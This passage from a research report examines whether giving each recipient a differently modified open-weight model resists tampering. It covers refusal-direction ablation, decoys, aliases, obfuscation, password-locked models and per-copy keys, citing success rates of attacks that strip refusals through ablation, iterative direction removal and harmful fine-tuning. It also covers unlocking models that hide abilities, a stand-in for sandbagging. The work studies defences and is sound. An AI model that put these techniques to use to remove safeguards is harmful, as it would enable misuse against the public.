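Refusal may already involve more than one direction in ordinary models. Young describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who used gradients to search for refusal directions and found cones of them. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. They also found that removing one direction can change the effect of another, even when the two are perpendicular. Another group found that removing several directions suppressed refusal better than removing one.

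Other results suggest that attackers often don't need to remove several directions. According to Young, one study found that changing a single direction was enough to control refusals of unsafe requests. Another found that one dominant direction controlled refusal in Llama 3 8B, while smaller ones, including one related to role-play, adjusted its effect. A developer who varied only the smaller directions would leave every copy with much the same weakness. Varying the whole cone might be better, but an attacker could still search for several directions on each copy.

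### Hiding refusal from the calculation

Instead of changing how the model refuses, a developer can make the refusal direction harder to measure. INSEP reduces the signal that the calculation relies on. It measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the refusal direction:

separability = (difference between the two averages)² ÷ (sum of the two variances)

If the averages are 4 apart and each variance is 1, separability is 16 ÷ 2 = 8. If the averages are only 1 apart, it falls to 0.5, and the groups overlap heavily. The developer trains a low-rank adapter to reduce separability while keeping the model's refusals and ordinary answers close to the original's. At each step, the developer chooses the prompts that are easiest to tell apart and recalculates the direction.

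On Qwen, Brugere and colleagues found that INSEP lowered harm after basic ablation from 0.80 to 0.05, and harm after the automated search from 0.85 to 0.17, with no loss in exam performance. These were the best results in their comparison among models that were not badly degraded. The attacker's prompts largely overlapped with the training prompts, but the defence also held when those prompts came from a separate collection. The researchers did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model.

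*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a defence that distorts the activations an attacker measures. The developer adds a "bait" to one layer to disguise the refusal signal in its output, then a correction to the next layer to repair the effect on the model's answers. An automated search looked for the edit that removed the most refusal from four models while changing their harmless answers very little. The best edits left refusal at an average of 16% on the undefended models and 72% on the defended ones. When the search could change harmless answers more, the averages fell to 4% and 54%. The search always calculated directions from differences between average activations, so the defence remains untested against other ways of finding them.

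Aliases are closer to what a developer of variants would want, because they come from random numbers. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, changes the matrices that write the refusal signal into a model's activations so that they write random vectors instead. If *W* is one of these matrices, *R* contains its main refusal directions and *A* contains the random replacements, the new matrix is

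*W* + (*A* − *R*)ᵀ*RW*

The product *RW* picks out the refusal signal. The formula subtracts this signal along its old directions and adds it back along the new ones. Truong then corrects the later matrices so that they respond to the aliases much as they did to the original signal.

Truong scored how inclined each model was to refuse, with higher scores meaning a stronger inclination. Ablation lowered the score of an undefended Llama 3 8B from 10.0 to 5.7 and the aliased version's from 10.2 to 7.8. On Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the undefended model's score from 7.1 to −16.0 and the aliased model's from 7.2 to −1.3. But adding aliases also reduced Gemma's score on school mathematics from 56% to 34%. Truong tested only one kind of ablation. In the wider tests by Brugere and colleagues, aliases kept harm low on Qwen, but they also left almost half of the model's answers incoherent.

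A developer could give each recipient a new set of aliases, so that an alias found in one copy would be useless on another. But aliases change how refusal is encoded more than how it works, so a calculation that finds the aliases in *P* would have a good chance of finding the different aliases in *Q*. Someone with both copies could also compare them to see which matrices the developer had changed. Truong warns that anyone who has the original weights can attack those instead.

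### A random decoy for each copy

Decoys can also distort the calculation, and they are easy to vary. In the defence by Muhamed and colleagues, the developer repurposes a few little-used neurons to measure how strongly an activation points in the refusal direction and then add a large shift in a perpendicular direction. When the strength of the refusal signal, *a*, is large and positive, the shift grows roughly with *a*², so harmful prompts produce far larger shifts than harmless ones. An attacker who compares activations from the two groups of prompts therefore mostly finds the decoy direction.

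Suppose harmful prompts raise the refusal activation by 1 and the decoy activation by 10. The calculated direction is (1, 10), which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the decoy direction and only 0.10 with the refusal direction. Removing it from an activation that contains only the refusal shift, (1, 0), leaves about (0.99, −0.10), so refusal is almost intact. But removing it from an activation that contains both shifts, (1, 10), eliminates both. Whether a large decoy protects refusal therefore depends on where in the model the decoy appears and how it varies between prompts.

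That may be why decoys in randomly chosen directions worked so badly. On Llama 3 8B, they reduced the success rate of ablation only from 85% to 72%. Muhamed and colleagues got much better results by simulating the attack and training the decoy directions to minimize ablation's effect on the model's answers. Ablation then succeeded only 1.8% of the time. An automated search for stronger edits succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 89% on the undefended model. Each training run took about two minutes on one graphics card, so a developer could make different decoys for many recipients. The training starts from random directions, and different starting points might lead to different decoys.

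Trained decoys therefore offer strong general resistance to ordinary ablation. Whether they also offer copy-specific resistance depends on what an attacker who has already broken *P* can reuse against *Q*. The direction that the standard calculation finds in *P* is mostly *P*'s decoy, and removing it from *Q* would do little. This does not help the developer, because removing that direction from *P* did not break *P* either.

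The attacker succeeds on *P* by finding the real refusal direction behind the decoy. The developer adds decoys without retraining the rest of the model, so copies made from the same original still share that direction, and the attacker can try it unchanged on *Q*. Removing it should also switch off *Q*'s decoys, since the decoy neurons respond to the refusal signal. Random decoys might therefore leave *Q* easier to break than a copy whose safeguard the developer had trained separately. The developer could rotate each copy's activations so that the direction from *P* no longer works on *Q*, but the attacker could then rerun the original method on *Q*.

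Muhamed and colleagues tested one such method. The attacker calculates a direction, removes it, and repeats this on what remains for up to eight rounds. Against a version with eight groups of decoys, the attack succeeded on up to 65% of requests. Its success rate reached 58% and 60% against two defences that rely on training, one of them ReFAT, and 75% against a third. The model with decoys was still usable after eight rounds, scoring 5.8 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.9 for the undefended model before any attack. ReFAT's score fell to 4.0.

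This attack doesn't depend on where the decoys point. If the developer chooses each copy's decoys in the same random way, no copy should be systematically harder to attack than another, and *c* is roughly the cost of one more run.

Adding decoys involves a trade-off. If a developer divides a fixed total strength *B* among *k* independent decoys, the weakest can have strength at most *B*/√*k*. With four decoys, the weakest has at most half the strength a single decoy could have. In one experiment, increasing the number of decoy groups from one to four raised the success rate of removing one direction from 10% to 27%, but lowered the success rate of removing 16 directions from 5% to 2%. A developer could give recipients different numbers of decoys, but attackers could respond by trying different numbers of directions.

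### Attacks that never look for the direction

A decoy shouldn't mislead an attacker who doesn't calculate a refusal direction. Young describes a method that adjusts parts of a model so that their outputs on harmful prompts become more like their outputs on harmless ones, which stay the same. In principle, this can affect any form of refusal that passes through those outputs, up to a limit set by the size of the edit. The method would also reduce any difference that a decoy creates between the two groups of outputs.

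A broader objective does not guarantee success. In Young's comparison of older and newer models, the newer model in each pair refused between 26 percentage points less and 34 points more than the older one after this method was applied. Young ran it only once on most models, so some of that spread may be due to chance. But a developer who varies only the refusal direction has no particular reason to expect this method to fail on a new copy.

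Harmful fine-tuning is even more general, because the attacker measures only the model's answers. On Llama 3.1, ART cut the success rate of ablation by about a third but left that of fine-tuning at 77%, the same as without ART. Combining ART with TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning to 43%, but ablation still succeeded 67% of the time, and an attacker can choose whichever works better. *Bait-and-Recover* states that its defense does not protect against fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues assume the attacker does not fine-tune, and Brugere and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate threat.

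Young also mentions a defence that doesn't stop attackers from removing refusal but makes most of the model's answers to hazardous requests false. This could frustrate an attacker who wants useful help, however they removed refusal. But giving each copy different false answers would not obviously make it harder to train the copies to give true ones.

### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would start with many copies of one model, each with its own randomly chosen safeguard. Attackers would work on one copy until it complied with harmful requests while remaining capable, and the researchers would record the time, computing power and failed attempts this took. The attackers would then attack a second copy using everything they had learned. A second team would attack the second copy without this knowledge, to show whether that copy was simply easier to break.

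The safeguards would have copy-specific resistance if both teams needed about the same effort to break the copy. They would lack it if the experienced team could break the copy by rerunning its program overnight, even if the program had taken months to develop. The researchers would need to repeat the comparison on several copies to make sure the result wasn't due to a lucky random seed.

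## What would tie a procedure to one copy, and what would it cost the attacker?

A procedure would stay tied to one copy if the developer withheld something the attack needs, hid it in the weights so well that nobody could extract it, or made the attacker do a lot of extra tuning for each copy. Withholding part of the model is the most practical option, but the recipient then does not get the complete weights. Nobody can yet hide the workings of a large network, and extra tuning mainly deters people with little skill or time.

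### Keeping part of the model back

In a split deployment, the recipient's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The two exchange activations for every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds longer.

This makes harmful fine-tuning difficult, because the server can withhold gradients. Refusal ablation may be harder to block. If the recipient's computer runs a layer where activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, an attacker can remove the refusal direction from the activations before sending them to the server.

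An attacker can also train a replacement for the missing layers on the server's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily rebuild small private parts of a model, but that researchers don't yet understand how the difficulty grows with the model's size or the share of it that is hidden. If the developer hid different layers for each recipient, the attacker would need a new replacement for each copy, but could train them all with the same program.

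Another option is to put the hidden part in secure hardware on the recipient's device. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) examines designs that shield part of a model this way and scramble the remaining weights. An attack called Collapse built accurate substitutes for models protected by earlier designs. Stronger scrambling reduced the substitutes' average accuracy to about what an attacker could get from the model's answers alone. The tests covered four models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers do not claim that the scheme withstands every attack.

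A developer could also release an encrypted model that computes on encrypted inputs, and keep to itself the ability to encrypt those inputs. Casper and colleagues say current software can handle only tens of millions of parameters this way, whereas many models in tampering experiments have about eight billion. They do not count split, hardware-locked or encrypted models as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model independently.

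Withholding a few parameter values is much simpler. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the developer changes a small set of sensitive parameters until the model is useless, and the key lists their positions and correct values. This can stop someone who steals the file. But a legitimate recipient who has used the key has an ordinary copy and can tamper with it. People can also steal or share the key. *Locket* (2025), which locks individual features of a model, avoids this risk by using no secret credentials.

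### Hiding how a complete model works

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand it. The most ambitious goal is a "virtual black box", where anything someone could efficiently work out from the obfuscated program, they could also work out by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. An attacker holding such a model could not extract useful gradients or activations, so they could not begin harmful fine-tuning or refusal ablation. Honest recipients could not fine-tune it either. An attacker could still look for malicious prompts or train another model on its answers.

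Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010, first published in 2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses one program as the input to another to show that scrambled code can reveal something that queries do not. A "vault" program outputs a secret number *β* when it receives a secret number *α*, and otherwise outputs zero. A "checker" program takes any program as input and outputs 1 if that program turns *α* into *β*. Someone who has both programs, however scrambled, can feed the vault to the checker and get 1. Someone who can only submit inputs will almost certainly never guess *α*, so they cannot distinguish the vault from a program that always outputs zero.

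The result also covers obfuscators that occasionally change an output. Under widely believed assumptions, it extends to shallow circuits of threshold units, which resemble simple neural networks. But Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived. They rule out only a method that works for all programs, which leaves open whether someone could obfuscate a particular language model.

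They also proposed weaker goals that their proof does not rule out. One is indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and give the same output for every input. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) shows how to construct it from four assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded.

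For copies that differ only by a function-preserving change, this guarantee would make attacks more general. Suppose a procedure removed the safeguard from 80% of obfuscated versions of *P* but only 20% of obfuscated versions of *Q*. Anyone could then run the procedure, check whether it worked, and tell the two apart better than by chance. That would violate the guarantee, so every efficient procedure must succeed about equally often on both. The guarantee doesn't cover copies that give different answers.

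In any case, indistinguishability obfuscation takes far too much computation to use on a language model. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) describes it as far from practical. The paper estimates that its design makes one step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but that step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹% of the estimated time to run the obfuscated program. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a Zero Knowledge newsletter about the team's work, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Even those figures overstate what the team had built by mid-2025. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) explained that the code implemented only part of the design and that its security settings might be too optimistic.

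The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, sets a goal of at least 64 bits for 2026. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 word fragments needs 17 bits per fragment, so 64 bits would hold only three fragments of a prompt. Security is also uncertain, as Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that all current candidates based on lattices, a kind of mathematics that may resist quantum computers, depend on new assumptions, many of which are known to be false.

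### Passwords as a test of per-copy keys

It would take much less effort to give each copy its own password and train it to show some ability only when the password appears in the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models this way to study hidden abilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Each model learned to answer as well as it could with the password and to imitate a much weaker model without it. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability through further training that never used the password.

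The researchers usually recovered most of the lost performance. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good examples but could mark the model's own attempts right or wrong, training on those marks still recovered most of the ability in programming and in criticising code. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model's answers were so poor that it rarely produced a correct one to learn from.

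Greenblatt and colleagues gave a model different passwords for different subjects or levels of difficulty, then trained it on examples from only one subject or level. This usually unlocked the others about as well as training on all of them, though the results varied on the multiple-choice test. All the passwords were in a single model, and using several made the locks weaker, so the experiment does not exactly reproduce separate copies. But the training never used any password, so a developer who gave each copy a different one would be changing something this procedure doesn't need.

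The models may have been easy to unlock partly because the researchers added the locks after the models already had the ability. In a test with tiny models, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock, but they did eventually unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also describes password-locked models as easy to unlock by prompting or further training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also had success with training, but warns that models that hide abilities for other reasons may be harder to unlock. None of these models had a lock specifically designed to resist training.

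### A key that rearranges the weights

A key can also work on the weights instead of the prompt. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to work in two arrangements. The public arrangement is the weights as released, and the private one is made by swapping some neurons and attention heads between layers according to a secret key. The swaps move about 5% of the parameters and, unlike a function-preserving change, alter what the model computes. The developer trains both arrangements together, then teaches the private one extra skills or facts while keeping the public one's behaviour the same.

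In one test, the private arrangement memorised 400 invented biographies. An attacker without the key fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of them and tried to recover the rest. After 100 passes through the data, the model had recovered none of the remaining facts. Knowing most of the key also helped little, since accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of it.

This is the best evidence here that a key can withstand fine-tuning. But invented facts are unusually easy to protect, because learning one person's age or salary doesn't help a model predict another's. Refusal is different, because learning to comply with some harmful requests often makes a model comply with others. The lock also did not stop the attacker from teaching the model new material. The public arrangement learned the attacker's half of the biographies about as quickly as a model that had never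 seen any.

El Feghali and colleagues tested models with at most 650 million parameters and offered no proof of security. They found that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which parameters the key moves. They did not test attackers who search systematically for the right swaps.

Making a separate key for every recipient would also be difficult. The developer has to prepare for each key during the main stage of training, and in the version with several keys, each one moves its own 5% of the parameters, so there can be at most 20 keys. A key for a model with 100 billion parameters would be only about 266 kilobytes, so a recipient could easily pass it on.

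### What fifty copies would cost

The total cost of breaking many copies depends on *R*, the hours needed to discover an attack, and *c*, which here means only the hours needed to apply it to one copy. For *N* copies, a general procedure costs

*R* + *Nc*

As an invented example, let *R* be 200 hours, *c* be 2 hours and *N* be 50. The general procedure takes 200 + 50 × 2 = 300 hours. A copy-specific attack needs a new discovery for every copy, so it takes 50 × (200 + 2) = 10,100 hours.

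Real defences could fall between these extremes, because some of what an attacker learns from one copy usually helps with another. If a share *s* of the discovery work carries over, the total becomes

*R* + (*N* − 1)(1 − *s*)*R* + *Nc*

| Share of discovery work that carries over | Total hours for 50 copies |
|---|---|
| All of it | 300 |
| 90% | 1,280 |
| 50% | 5,200 |
| None | 10,100 |

The developer loses most of the benefit well before attacks become fully general. If 90% of the work carries over from one copy to the others, the attacker's total work is about an eighth of what it would be if none carried over.

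### What makes another copy expensive

A defender can raise *c* by making each training run slower or more demanding. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, replace blocks of a model with deep stacks of thin layers that have about as many parameters. Training then needs much more memory because it has to store activations from every layer in the stack, while running the model slows down less. Refusal ablation would largely avoid the extra memory use, but honest recipients who want to fine-tune would not. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that an attacker who can see all the weights can reverse simple structural defences.

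A developer can also make it harder for an attacker to tell whether tampering has worked. Anckaert and colleagues suggested that a program use one licence check 90% of the time and a different one otherwise, so that a cracker who had removed only the usual check might think they had finished. A model could similarly have a second safeguard that acts on a random tenth of harmful requests. But an attacker would have only a 12% chance of missing it after 20 harmful requests and about a 0.5% chance after 50, and a computer can run that many tests quickly.

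The number of trials a search takes depends heavily on whether the attacker can see partial success. Suppose a developer makes 20 random yes-or-no choices for each copy, and an attack works only if its settings match all of them. If each correct setting improves the result a little, the attacker can test the choices one at a time and needs about 20 trials. If nothing improves until all 20 are right, the attacker needs about 524,000 trials on average, which would take a year at one minute each. The rearranging key in the biography test was more like the second case, since knowing 85% of it was almost useless. Most safeguards give attackers more feedback, because an edit that removes part of the refusal raises the attack success rate.

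Automation further reduces the attacker's work by replacing a person's time with a computer's. If a new copy takes 40 trials of 15 minutes each, the search takes ten hours on one machine or one hour on ten, but the attacker may spend only a few minutes starting it. Writing the search program is part of *R*, so the attacker does it only once. To keep *c* high, the developer needs variation that an automated search cannot handle without substantial computation or human time.

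### Who a higher cost deters

A modest rise in *c* deters some people but not others. Imagine 50 recipients who would each like to tamper with their copy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 would spend at most one hour on it, 15 would spend up to 20 hours, and five would spend up to 500. If a published procedure takes two hours, 20 of the 50 will go ahead. Raising the time to 30 hours leaves five, and raising it to 200 hours still leaves five.

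Casual users who follow instructions and cannot fix a program when it fails will probably give up first. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a similar case for releasing separate filters with a model. Anyone with the weights can switch them off, but they still deter unsophisticated users and help prevent accidental misuse. A well-funded group can hire specialists and rent computers, so an extra day per copy makes little difference. Variants would also not affect attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, a group that Rosati and colleagues leave out.

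Casual users may not stay deterred. If one of the five determined recipients turns the 30-hour attack into a program that runs unattended, the other 45 can use it without understanding it. They may still need suitable hardware, so defences that make the attack require a lot of memory could still deter some of them.

### When one tampered copy is enough

The totals for 50 copies matter only if someone needs to break 50 copies. An attacker who wants one harmful model spends *R* + *c*, or 202 hours with the figures above, whether the attack is general or copy-specific. Since people can share tampered weights, everyone else may be able to use that model without breaking another copy.

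Variation could make the first break easier. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of being unusually weak, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 copies is weak is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Attackers who can obtain many copies, or who each try their own and compare results, need to find only one weak copy. A developer who gave everyone the same carefully tested copy would avoid this risk.

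Separate copies still matter when a tampered copy from elsewhere is a poor substitute. A company may have trained its copy on private records. An employee who wants that copy to misuse the records gains little from another recipient's model and still has to run a procedure on the company's copy, so the protection depends on how high the developer has made *c*. A device may also be built to run only the copy made for it. That protection depends on the hardware, because it fails if the owner can switch off the check.
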